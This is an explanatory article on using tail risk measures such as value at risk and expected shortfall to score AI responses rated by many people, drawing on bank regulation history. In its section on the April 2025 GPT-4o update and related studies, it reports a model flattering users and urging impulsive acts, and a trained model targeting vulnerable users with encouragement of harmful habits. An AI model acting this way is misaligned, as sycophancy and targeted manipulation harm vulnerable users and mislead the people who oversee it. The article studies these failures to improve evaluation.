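# Choosing a tail risk measure for scoring AI responses rated by many people

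## How an average rating can hide a badly served minority

A tail risk measure is a number that describes how bad the worst part of a range of outcomes is. Banks use such measures to judge how much money they might lose in bad conditions. The same arithmetic works for an AI response that many people have rated, such as a chatbot's answer to a question about a family quarrel. The measure then describes how badly the answer serves the people it serves worst.

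Developers usually score a response by something close to an average, which is easy to compute and explain and loses little information when raters broadly agree. But an average can give a good score to a response that most people like and a few find harmful. Tail measures give more weight to the lowest ratings, though different tail measures can rank the same responses differently, even when they use the same ratings.

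### From many ratings to one score

Raters usually either score a single response or choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected both kinds of judgement for open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. Twenty-five independent annotators judged each item, giving 31,250 judgements in total. Data this dense are uncommon. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers running a system at scale usually have no direct ratings from many people for each response, and must instead estimate how much raters disagree.

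Training needs one number per response, and the common source of that number is a reward model: a model that developers train on human judgements to predict how people would rate a response. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the standard recipe. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits a reward r to each response so that the gap between two rewards predicts how often people prefer one to the other. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model the prediction is

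share preferring y to y′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

If 70% of annotators prefer y, a perfect fit puts r(y) about 0.85 above r(y′). The gap is the same regardless of who the other 30% were or how strongly they objected. Many developers also take a majority vote before fitting, so a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split yield the same label.

Halpern and colleagues also explain that when annotators truly disagree, a fully flexible reward model fitted to unlimited data ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random annotator prefers the response to a random alternative. Borda scoring tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, which gives a minority some protection. A small minority gets little, because four raters in a hundred can move a Borda score by at most four percentage points, however badly the response serves them. Jiang and colleagues also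 found that real reward models match human ratings less well on responses that split the annotators, even when overall quality is comparable.

Developers use the resulting score in different ways. A system can generate several candidate answers to a user's question and return the one with the highest estimated mean, which is how Zou and colleagues describe standard reranking. A company can compare two versions of a model by showing each to some of its users and counting approvals (an A/B test). In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the high-scoring kind. Small scoring errors grow during this training. Halpern and colleagues point out that strong optimisation can turn a slight gap in reward between two responses into a large shift in which of them the model produces.

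A model can predict the overall result exactly while its predictions for every group are wrong. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical question with two possible answers and two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose the first answer. A model that reverses these percentages still predicts the overall 50–50 split exactly, but is off by 60 percentage points in each group.

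### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. The company's post-mortem a few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the update came to be released despite these problems.

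OpenAI used aggregate approval at two points in the update. During training, it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before launch, it ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the launch process included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive signals, which it now says was the wrong decision.

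Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that users in the test preferred this version's responses to those of the other candidates and were more likely to return to it daily. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to putting too much weight on short-term feedback, and conceded that a single default personality cannot suit 500 million weekly users.

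Neither OpenAI nor the Times says how many people this update harmed, and it was live for only a few days. The evidence of serious harm comes from ChatGPT use more widely. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the version the company reverted to in April was also sycophantic.

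The people at most risk are a small share of users. Altman spoke of "a very small percentage of users" in fragile mental states. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that around 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. These figures count signs of distress, which ChatGPT may not have caused. Mental health professionals told the Times that the company might be understating the risk, since people prone to delusional thinking may make up 5% to 15% of the population. Even 0.07% of ChatGPT's users at the time was about 560,000 people. Yet if a response did the worst possible harm to only those people, its average on a ten-point scale would change by less than a hundredth of a point.

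Even before they are averaged, ratings can miss harm, because people sometimes approve of responses that harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common severe kind, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, exchanges with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was also above average where the transcript showed a user adopting a false belief. It was well below average where users had acted on the assistant's words or adopted its value judgements, probably because many of them later expressed regret in the same conversation.

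In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model higher for quality and trust than a non-sycophantic one, although it left them less willing to repair a conflict with another person. The effect was not limited to vulnerable people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded encouragement of their own harmful habits. Even when these users made up only 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and encourage those habits, while giving everyone else proper advice.

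In that simulation, the harmed 2% are among the satisfied customers, so no score computed from their clicks would flag the problem, whether it averages the clicks or uses only the worst ones. A tail measure can find a badly served minority only if the ratings reflect the harm, which may mean asking the same user some weeks later or asking a clinician. Experts also sometimes disagree with one another. According to OpenAI, clinicians who assessed ChatGPT's responses on mental health topics agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

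### Loss, tail and three ways to score it

Risk measures use losses, which are ratings expressed so that a higher number means more harm or dissatisfaction for the rater. On a satisfaction scale from 0 to 10, the loss is 10 minus the rating. The losses that a stated population of raters assigns to one response form its loss distribution. The tail is the worst part of that distribution, and the level α (alpha) is the share of raters outside the tail. At a level of 95%, the tail is the 5% of raters with the highest losses. In the formulas below, L is the loss of a rater drawn at random.

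Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that a share α of raters does not exceed. In other words it is a percentile:

VaR(α) = the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ α

With 100 raters and a level of 95%, we sort the raters from lowest to highest loss and take the 95th rater's loss.

Expected shortfall, or ES, is the average loss among the worst 1 − α of raters. Some authors use the name conditional value at risk, or CVaR, for the same quantity. Formally it averages every percentile from α upwards:

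ES(α) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from α to 1

For the same 100 raters this is just the mean of the five highest losses.

The entropic measure has no cut-off. Every rater counts, but severe losses count exponentially more:

Ent(θ) = (1/θ) × log(mean of exp(θ × L))

The entropic risk measure raises e to the power of θ times each loss, averages the results over all raters, then takes the natural logarithm and divides by θ to return to the original scale. θ (theta) is a positive number that expresses aversion to severe losses. The measure approaches the ordinary mean as θ nears zero and the single worst loss as θ grows. Zou and colleagues apply the same formula to satisfaction instead of loss, with a minus sign in front and another in the exponent, so that a higher value is better.

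All three measures come from finance, where bank regulators have since moved from VaR to ES. There, the distribution describes one firm's uncertain future loss, and α is a probability. For a rated response, the distribution describes how harm is spread across people, and α is a share of those people, so the future need not be uncertain.

### One example with 100 raters

Suppose 100 people rate three responses to the same prompt on a loss scale from 0 to 10. Response A is mediocre and gets a 2 from all 100. Response B gets a 1 from 96 raters and a 10 from the other 4. Response C gets a 1 from 90 raters and a 4 from the other 10.

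| Score (lower is better) | A | B | C | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 1.36 | 1.3 | C |
| VaR at 95% | 2 | 1 | 4 | B |
| ES at 95% | 2 | 8.2 | 4 | A |
| Entropic, θ = 1 | 2 | 6.78 | 2.07 | A |
| Entropic, θ = 0.1 | 2 | 1.57 | 1.34 | C |

By the mean, C ranks first, B is close behind, and A is last, although A serves nobody badly. By VaR at 95%, B ranks first. When B's raters are ordered from lowest loss to highest, the 95th has a loss of 1. The four raters with a loss of 10 come later, so the size of their losses doesn't affect the score. B's VaR would be the same if those losses were 2. C ranks last by VaR because its ten dissatisfied raters are in places 91 to 100, which include the 95th.

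ES reverses the order of B and C. B's worst five ratings are the four 10s and one of the 1s, so its ES is (4 × 10 + 1)/5 = 8.2. C's worst five ratings are all 4s, so its ES is 4. A has the best ES, at 2.

The entropic result depends on θ. At θ = 1, a loss of 10 becomes exp(10), or about 22,000, while a loss of 1 becomes 2.7. B's four unhappy raters therefore account for nearly all of its score, and A's score of 2 is slightly better than C's 2.07. At θ = 0.1, the same two losses become 2.7 and 1.1, which removes most of the extra weight on severe losses, and C ranks first again, as it does under the mean. A and C swap places at a θ of about 0.93.

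Choosing A over B spares four people eight points of loss each but adds one point of loss for each of the other 96, so it saves 32 points in total and adds 96. Whether A is the better choice depends on what a 10 means. It probably isn't if a 10 means that the answer was irritating, but most people would choose A if a 10 means that the answer pushed someone towards self-harm.

Pairwise comparisons would not show how badly the minority is served either. If each rater prefers the response with the lower loss, B beats A by 96 votes to 4, and the count would be the same if the four had given B a 3 instead of a 10. Computing ES or the entropic measure requires the size of each loss, which pairwise comparisons do not record.

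## Deciding whose ratings form the distribution

Before choosing a tail measure, a developer has to decide which loss distribution to apply it to. For responses A, B and C there was only one choice, because 100 people had rated three fixed texts. A deployed model answers many prompts, can answer the same prompt differently each time, and may serve the same person for months. Its losses can therefore form several distributions, and a model that does well in the tail of one can do badly in the tail of another.

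### Four different tails

For a fixed prompt and answer, the tail over raters consists of the people whom the answer serves worst. Response B's ES of 8.2 is a score for this kind of tail.

The tail over prompts is the set of prompts whose answers have the worst average ratings, and some training methods select prompts this way. It shows which topics the model handles badly for people in general, such as tax law or drug doses.

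The tail over samples consists of the worst answers the model might write to a given prompt. Suppose one answer in 25 harms everyone who reads it. A panel of any size will miss the problem 96% of the time if it rates one answer, and about 36% of the time if it rates 25.

The tail over users averages each person's losses across everything they have asked and picks out the people with the worst histories.

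Few datasets support all of these calculations. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five prompt–response pairs on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness. The 27,375 ratings cover 1,761 pairs, so each pair has only 3.1 raters on average. Raters usually disagreed, giving differing scores in 85.3% of cases, but three people per pair are too few to contain a worst 5%, and five pairs per person make a very short rating history.

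*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) uses a design better suited to measuring tails. The same 100 people rated the harmfulness of all 150 prompts, so a developer can compute tails over raters, over prompts and over each person's full set of ratings. However, the participants rated only the prompts and saw no responses, so a developer can't use the data to compute a tail over sampled responses.

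### The order of averaging

Suppose two models each answer 100 prompts once, and the same 100 people rate every answer. Each answer from Model X gets the same ratings as response B, with a loss of 1 from 96 people and a loss of 10 from the other four. Everyone gives Model Y's answers a loss of 1 on 95 prompts and a loss of 5 on the other five.

If we average the raters first, each of Model X's answers scores 1.36. The 95% ES over prompts is the average of the worst five prompts, which is also 1.36. Model Y's worst five prompts average 5, so Model X looks much better.

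We can instead calculate ES over the raters for each answer, then average across prompts. Each of Model X's answers has an ES of 8.2, so its average over the 100 prompts is also 8.2. Raters agree about each of Model Y's answers, so its ES is 1 on 95 prompts and 5 on the other five, and its average is (95 × 1 + 5 × 5)/100 = 1.2. Model Y now looks much better, although both calculations use ES at 95% on the same 10,000 ratings.

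A developer could also pool all 10,000 ratings and average the worst 500. Model X would get 8.2 and Model Y would get 5. The developer could not tell from the pooled score alone that Model X gets poor ratings from certain people and Model Y gets them on certain prompts.

Rankings of real models are sometimes less sensitive than this. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark for advice that strays from the user's goal, uses two raters per response. A response can be counted as a failure when either rater objects, when both do, or when their average score is high enough. The failure rates depend on which rule is used, but the model rankings are similar, with rank correlations between 0.91 and 0.99. However, two raters will rarely include anyone from a minority of 4%, so this is weak evidence that tails over raters can be ignored.

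### The same people or different people each time

On each of 100 prompts, Model X harms four people in every hundred, who could be the same four each time or a different four. If they are the same four, each has an average loss of 10, while everyone else has an average loss of 1. If the harm rotates evenly, each person has a loss of 10 on four prompts and 1 on the other 96, so everyone's average loss is 1.36.

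| Score (lower is better) | Model X, same four people | Model X, rotating | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all ratings | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.2 |
| Average the raters, then ES over prompts | 1.36 | 1.36 | 5 |
| ES over raters, then average the prompts | 8.2 | 8.2 | 1.2 |
| Average each person's history, then ES over people | 8.2 | 1.36 | 1.2 |

The two versions of Model X differ only in the last row. The score there can never exceed the one in the row before it, because on any single prompt the five people with the worst histories cannot have a higher average loss than the five people who did worst on that prompt. The gap between the two rows therefore indicates how much the harm shifts from person to person across prompts. It is zero when the same people always do worst and large when the harm rotates through the whole group.

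To compute the last row, a developer has to know which ratings came from the same person, but many preference datasets discard this information. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, explain that without rater identities, infinitely many mixtures of people could have produced the same preference shares. No analysis can then recover the real mixture, however much data there is.

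Averaging over a person's history also has a drawback, because it lets 96 good answers make up for four bad ones. That is reasonable if the bad answers were dull recipes. But if one of them encouraged someone to stop taking their medication, the good answers don't make up for it, and a tail score computed over the raters of that single answer is more relevant.

### What a rating scale can support

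Most rating scales are ordinal, meaning a higher number indicates more harm but the steps need not be equal. Going from a 7 to an 8 may be a much larger increase in harm than going from a 1 to a 2.

VaR requires the least from such a scale because it depends only on the order of the points. If we relabel the points without changing their order, VaR moves to the new label of the same point, and the ranking of responses stays the same. Economists call this property ordinal covariance. *Ordinal aggregation and quantiles* (Chambers, 2007) considers rules that combine many people's wellbeing into one social score. It shows that rules can be written as quantiles, which include percentiles, if they satisfy ordinal covariance and a mild condition that the score should respect improvements in people's wellbeing.

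The mean and ES lack this property. Suppose raters feel that a 4 is nearly as bad as a 10, and we relabel each 4 as a 9. Response C's worst five ratings now average 9, while B's still average 8.2, so B overtakes C on ES. It also does so on the mean. The order by VaR is B, A, C both before and after the relabeling.

*Lambda-quantiles under the microscope* (2026) classifies several risk measures by how much relabelling they allow. The mean and ES work unchanged with a new zero point or a new unit, such as a switch from a ten-point to a hundred-point scale. The entropic measure also works unchanged with a new zero point, but a new unit requires a new θ. For example, a θ of 1 on a scale from 0 to 10 corresponds to a θ of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

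Most people would want to count the size of response B's four worst losses even on an imperfect scale, and VaR leaves it out. ES includes it, but a purist could object that only percentiles are legitimate for ordinal ratings. A developer who uses ES should therefore be ready to argue that the steps near the top of the scale represent roughly equal amounts of harm, or check that the ranking stays the same under some plausible relabellings of the scale.

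All of these measures, including VaR, require comparing one person's rating with another's. Sorting 100 raters by loss assumes that one person's loss of 8 is worse than another's loss of 6. ES also assumes that, within the tail, lowering one person's loss from 10 to 9 is worth as much as lowering another's from 8 to 7.

Ali and colleagues found that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than white participants did. The ratings alone don't show whether women experienced more harm from the same text or were more willing to choose a high number.

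*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) examines how groups use an ordinal scale from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). Its first dataset contains ratings of AI-generated images by crowd raters from 30 groups, defined by ethnicity, age and gender, along with safe-or-unsafe verdicts from trained experts. The paper tests whether experts were more likely to call an image unsafe with each step up in a group's score, and how well the group's scores separated unsafe images from safe ones.

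Latinx and East Asian groups separated unsafe from safe images about as well as other groups did, but the finer gradations in their scores matched the experts' verdicts least well. Among East Asian raters as a whole, the share of images that experts considered unsafe did not rise consistently as scores rose from 1 to 3. When the standard was the rest of the crowd instead of the experts, Black groups matched it least well on both tests. The researchers suggest that the crowd's collective judgement may not capture severity as historically marginalised groups perceive it. A group can therefore appear to use the scale badly because the standard reflects other people's views. The researchers warn against using their metrics to exclude anyone.

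Their second dataset has 107,620 online comments, which people scored for toxicity on a similar five-point scale. In this dataset, finer gradations matched the crowd's judgement less well among raters who considered religion important and among LGBTQ+ raters.

Raters also differ in how they use the scale. Someone who gives a 10 to anything they dislike will often land in the tail, while a more reserved person with the same complaint gives a 6 and stays out of it. One correction is to measure each loss relative to that rater's own average, but this would erase the worst problem in the example. The four people whom Model X always harms have an average loss of 10, so their adjusted losses would all be zero, like everyone else's.

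A rating scale also has a maximum, which limits how much severity ES can reflect. Suppose one of response B's four unhappy raters suffered harm that would deserve a 40 if the scale went that high. ES would then be (3 × 10 + 40 + 1)/5 = 14.2, but because the scale stops at 10, it remains 8.2. Once everyone in the tail has chosen the maximum, ES is no more sensitive than VaR to how severe the harm is.

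Examples at the ends of the scale help with both the ceiling and comparability. Li and colleagues told participants that 0 meant a question about the weather in Seattle and 100 meant a request for help with trafficking children, and asked them to place everything else in between according to their own values. These examples leave plenty of room for severe harm, though they probably squeeze ordinary dissatisfaction into the bottom of the scale. They fix only the two ends, so people can still disagree about what a 50 means.

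### When raters only choose safe or unsafe

Many safety datasets record a yes-or-no judgement. If each rater's loss is 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe", then p, the share of raters who choose "unsafe", fully determines the loss distribution, and all three measures are simple functions of p.

For VaR, the share of raters with a loss of 0 is 1 − p. If that share is at least α, the percentile is 0, and otherwise it is 1:

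VaR(α) = 0 if p ≤ 1 − α, and 1 if p > 1 − α

At a level of 95%, VaR is simply a test of whether more than 5% of raters consider the response unsafe.

For ES, the tail is a share 1 − α of the raters. If p is smaller than that, the tail contains all the "unsafe" votes and some "safe" ones, and its average is p/(1 − α). If p is larger, every vote in the tail is "unsafe" and the average is 1:

ES(α) = min(1, p/(1 − α))

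*Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) gives the same formula for the errors of a classifier, with the share of errors in place of p.

For the entropic measure, a share p of raters contributes exp(θ) and the rest contribute exp(0), which is 1:

Ent(θ) = (1/θ) × log(1 + p × (exp(θ) − 1))

This rises steadily with p for every positive θ.

| Share choosing "unsafe" | VaR at 95% | ES at 95% | Entropic, θ = 1 |
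|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.017 |
| 4% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.066 |
| 6% | 1 | 1 | 0.098 |
| 30% | 1 | 1 | 0.416 |

None of the measures scores a response with a higher p as better, so for a single prompt they differ only in which responses they distinguish between. VaR only separates responses on one side of 5% from those on the other. ES distinguishes between responses up to 5% and treats everything beyond as equally bad. The entropic measure distinguishes between responses at every value of p, but it ranks them exactly as p does, so it adds nothing to a simple count. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) calls this effect criterion collapse and proves that, with losses of 0 and 1, a model with the lowest possible error rate is also optimal under quantiles, ES, the entropic measure and many other criteria.

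The measures can still give different results after a developer averages over prompts. Suppose one model has an unsafe share of 5% on each of two prompts, and another has 0% on one and 10% on the other. The average share is 5% for both models, but the average ES at 95% is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, because ES is 1 whether the share is 5% or 10%.

DICES, an early dataset with unusually many raters per item, shows how quickly ES can reach its limit. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) noted in *DICES Dataset* that most annotation tasks used three to five raters. They collected 60 to 70 ratings, from raters in the United States and India, for each of 990 conversations in which people deliberately tried to provoke unsafe replies from a chatbot. For another 350 such conversations, 123 raters in the United States judged every one, and the researchers kept 104 of those raters after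 quality checks.

Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to a series of safety questions, and a single "yes" made their overall verdict unsafe. In the set of 350 conversations, 33% of verdicts were unsafe, just over 60% were safe and 6% were unsure. If we count "unsure" as safe, a conversation with 33% unsafe verdicts has an ES of 1 at any level above 67%. At the 95% level, a conversation that only 5% of raters judged unsafe would get the same maximum score as one that most raters judged unsafe.

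A majority vote has the opposite fault. In the same set, the crowd's majority verdict differed from an expert's in 34% of conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%.

Very small panels make binary labels even coarser. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants marked answers as acceptable or unacceptable, with three people judging each of 107 prompts. With three raters, p can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so a single objection takes both VaR and ES at 95% to their maximum. A developer may also want a finer score because majority approval often failed to single out one answer in this study. For 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three candidate answers had majority support.

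Two methods can recover some gradation. The first is to have the same people label many responses, as in the 350 DICES conversations. Each person's share of unsafe verdicts can then take many values between 0 and 1, so a tail over users becomes informative again. The second is to ask raters for severity. When Ali and colleagues trained seven models on toxicity ratings, a five-point scale reduced toxicity about 22% more than a two-point version of the ratings. Keeping every rating worked about 53% better than a majority vote, although averaging the ratings did nearly as well. The researchers measured average toxicity, as judged by another AI model, so these results do not establish which format best protects the people served worst.

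### Which people the raters stand for

A panel of raters stands in for a population, which could be a country's adults, a product's users, or the people likely to send a particular prompt. Response B has a loss of 10 for four raters, or 4% of the panel. If it answers a question about insulin and those four are the only diabetics on the panel, nearly everyone who would actually ask the question may have that loss.

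Weights can correct for a panel whose mix of raters differs from that of the target population. To compute a weighted ES, we sort raters by loss as before, but fill the worst 5% by weight instead of by headcount. Suppose response B's four unhappy raters represent a group that makes up 1% of the population. They then fill one fifth of the tail, and ES falls from 8.2 to (1 × 10 + 4 × 1)/5 = 2.8. If the group makes up 8% of the population, it fills the whole tail and ES rises to 10.

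In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models. They collected similar numbers of comparisons from each of 22 demographic groups, then weighted the overall ranking to match census data. Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral ranked second among people aged 18 to 34 in the United Kingdom and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Census weights suit a claim about a country's residents, but a chatbot's users may be much younger, and a developer scoring the product for them would need different weights.

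Weighting can't represent a group that has no raters. A random sample of 1,000 ChatGPT users has only about an even chance of including at least one of the 0.07% with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and people in a crisis are unlikely to sign up for rating work. The panel that Ali and colleagues recruited had 46 people over 60, about 4% of the total, and 18 people who used the pronouns they/them. With their ratings spread over 1,761 pairs, both groups were too small to estimate a separate tail for either. A developer has to recruit members of such groups separately or ask people who know them well, such as clinicians.

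Quality checks change the population too. Ali and colleagues removed about a quarter of the people they recruited. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that, in the PluriHarms ratings, the most consistent raters judged prompts significantly more harmful than the least consistent did. In simulated panels of five, keeping only the more consistent half reversed the majority verdict on 17 prompts. A filter meant to remove noise can therefore shift the whole loss distribution, and it could also remove people with unusual but sincere complaints.

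### Individuals and named groups

Developers can also look for badly served people by computing an average loss for each named group, such as women over 55, and reporting the worst one. This works well when the harm is concentrated in particular groups. If response B's 100 raters are divided into ten groups of ten and all four unhappy raters are in one group, that group's average is 4.6 and every other group's is 1. If the four are in different groups, each of those groups averages only 1.9. ES over individuals is 8.2 in both cases.

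The people a response harms often belong to different recorded groups. Li and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9% when they allowed traits to interact. These figures are low partly because most of the variance came from differences between the prompts, so they understate how much traits matter for disagreement about any one prompt. But Ali and colleagues found only modest agreement on toxicity within groups, between 0.33 and 0.44 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Dividing people into smaller groups soon leaves too little data in each, and Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues note that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

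The average of a large group is less sensitive to one odd rating than the average of the five worst individuals. Group scores also let a developer see who is badly served, which they need to know to fix the problem or check for discrimination. A developer who has rater identities and a few recorded traits can compute both group and individual scores from the same ratings. If ES is high and every group's average is low, the badly served people probably share none of the recorded traits, and the developer may learn more about the cause from their comments or the prompts they objected to.

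## Percentile scores and what bank regulators learned from them

Value at risk (VaR) is the simplest tail measure to compute. For 100 raters at a level of 95%, it is the 95th loss when losses are sorted from smallest to largest. For other panel sizes, a developer multiplies the number of raters by the level and rounds up. With 30 raters the product is 28.5, so VaR is the 29th loss. With fewer than 20 raters, VaR at 95% is always the worst rating anyone gave.

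Many software percentile functions depart from this rule by interpolating between neighbouring losses, which changes the result when the cut-off falls next to a jump. If five raters instead of four had given response B a 10, the 95th loss would still be 1, but the Python library NumPy would by default return 1.45.

VaR is easy to explain. A VaR of 3 at the 95% level means that 95% of raters had a loss of 3 or less. The score is a point on the rating scale, it depends only on the order of the points, and one careless rater can barely change it. It also converts easily into a target, because VaR at 95% is 3 or less exactly when no more than 5% of raters have a loss above 3. Checking that target only requires counting the raters above 3, and how far above 3 they are makes no difference.

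### What a percentile leaves out

A measure has tail blindness if its value doesn't depend on how bad the losses beyond its cut-off are. The table shows how each score changes when we change response B's four worst losses. The last row uses a hypothetical scale that goes beyond 10.

| Loss of B's four unhappy raters | Mean | VaR at 95% | ES at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.04 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.36 | 1 | 8.2 |
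| 40 | 2.56 | 1 | 32.2 |

Response A scores 2 on all three measures. In the last row, even the mean ranks B below A, because four very large losses are enough to raise the average of all 100. VaR ranks B above A in every row, and would do so no matter how large those four losses became. A percentile can therefore protect people beyond the cut-off less than the mean, which it was supposed to improve on.

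VaR can also change abruptly. If five people gave B a 10, its VaR would still be 1, but with six it would jump to 10. A small change in the level can cause the same jump. B's VaR is 1 at a level of 96% and 10 at 97%, so a developer with no strong reason to prefer either level can move B from near the bottom of the scale to the top.

Raising the VaR level shrinks the unmeasured share but does not eliminate it. At 99%, VaR would reflect B's four unhappy raters but leave out the worst 1%, which is five million people for a product with 500 million weekly users. Even at 99.9%, it could leave out all of the 0.07% of ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

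### From the 1996 rules to the financial crisis

Bank regulators used a percentile for years before they decided to replace it. A bank's trading book is the shares, bonds, derivatives and other positions that it holds to trade. Regulators make the bank fund part of this book with capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses, and they require more capital for riskier positions. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a forum for supervisors from more than two dozen countries and territories, sets common standards, which its members then write into their own rules.

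In 1996 the Committee let banks calculate this capital with their own statistical models. Each model had to estimate a ten-day VaR at 99%, which is the loss that the bank has a 99% chance of not exceeding over ten trading days. Banks then had to multiply that figure by at least three, which left a margin for error. But two portfolios with the same VaR still needed the same capital, even if their losses beyond it were very different.

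When the Committee asked for comments on its next set of standards, Basel II, *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001) warned that the proposals could make the financial system less stable. Much of its case rests on the idea that risk is endogenous, meaning that it depends on how banks react to it. When prices fall and become more volatile, every bank's VaR rises, banks that reach their limits have to sell, and the sales push prices down further. The paper argues that VaR can therefore cause crashes that would not otherwise happen, and Daníelsson and colleagues regretted that the Committee had not considered how banks would respond to the new rules. They also objected that the usual statistical models underestimate the risk of different assets falling together.

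Later that year, *The Emperor has no Clothes* (Daníelsson, 2001) surveyed risk models across several kinds of market data and found that their forecasts were fragile and too volatile. Daníelsson argued that data from stable times give little guidance in a crisis, and that a regulatory VaR can mislead and sometimes even increase risk.

The financial crisis that began in 2007 brought large losses in trading books, especially on securitisations, which bundle loans into tradeable securities. The Basel Committee responded in July 2009 with Basel 2.5, a package that raised capital requirements substantially and added a second VaR that banks calculated from a period of market stress. In its *Fundamental review of trading book capital requirements*, published for consultation in May 2012, the Committee acknowledged that Basel 2.5 largely built on the existing framework. It proposed moving from VaR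 to ES because ES captures tail risk better.

### How a percentile rewards tail risk

The Basel Committee's second consultation, *Fundamental review of the trading book* (October 2013), reports that ten-day VaR under the 1996 rules failed to capture tail risk and also gave banks an incentive to take it on.

Suppose a bank sells insurance against a rare event. It has a 99.2% chance of earning $1 million and a 0.8% chance of losing $100 million. The loss has a probability below 1%, so it lies beyond the cut-off, and the 99th percentile of the bank's losses is a gain of $1 million. If the bank sells ten times as much of this insurance, its VaR improves because the 99th percentile becomes a gain of $10 million, even though the possible loss grows to $1 billion.

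The trade also makes an average profit of about $192,000 per $1 million of premium, so a bank limited only by VaR would want as much of it as possible. Spreading the same money over two unrelated events would be more prudent but would raise VaR sharply, because VaR is not subadditive. ES at 97.5% averages the worst 2.5% of outcomes, including the disaster, and is about $31 million for the small trade and $313 million for the large one.

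Nobody can say precisely how much tail risk banks took on because of VaR, since bonuses based on annual profits and the expectation of bailouts encouraged the same trades. The arithmetic shows only that the rule required no extra capital for such positions.

### Why 97.5% replaced 99%

When the Committee changed the measure to ES, it also lowered the level from 99% to 97.5%. Keeping the 99% level would have raised the figure by about 15% for losses that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The Committee described ES at 97.5% as giving "a broadly similar level of risk capture".

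We can check this with a normal distribution that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Let z(α) be its percentile at level α and φ the height of the bell curve. VaR is z(α) itself. To get ES, we average all the losses above z(α), and for a normal distribution the integral has a simple answer:

ES(α) = φ(z(α)) / (1 − α)

For a standard normal distribution, VaR at 99% is 2.33. ES at 97.5% is the height of the density curve at z = 1.96 (0.0584) divided by the tail probability (0.025), which gives 2.34. A bank with normally distributed losses would therefore get nearly the same figure from either measure.

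Market losses usually have fatter tails than a normal distribution, meaning that extreme losses occur more often. Student's t distribution is a common model for them. It is also bell-shaped, but its tails get fatter as a parameter called the degrees of freedom falls. The table gives losses in units of each distribution's scale, so the useful comparison is within a row.

| Distribution of losses | VaR at 99% | ES at 97.5% | ES divided by VaR |
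|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.33 | 2.34 | 1.00 |
| Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom | 3.75 | 3.99 | 1.07 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 4.54 | 5.04 | 1.11 |
| Student's t, 2 degrees of freedom | 6.96 | 8.83 | 1.27 |

The new measure thus requires about as much capital as the old one from a bank with ordinary risks, and more from a bank with fat tails. The Committee also expected it to give more stable results and often to be less sensitive to extreme outliers. It can be less sensitive even though it includes the outliers, because the old measure was a percentile much further out in the tail.

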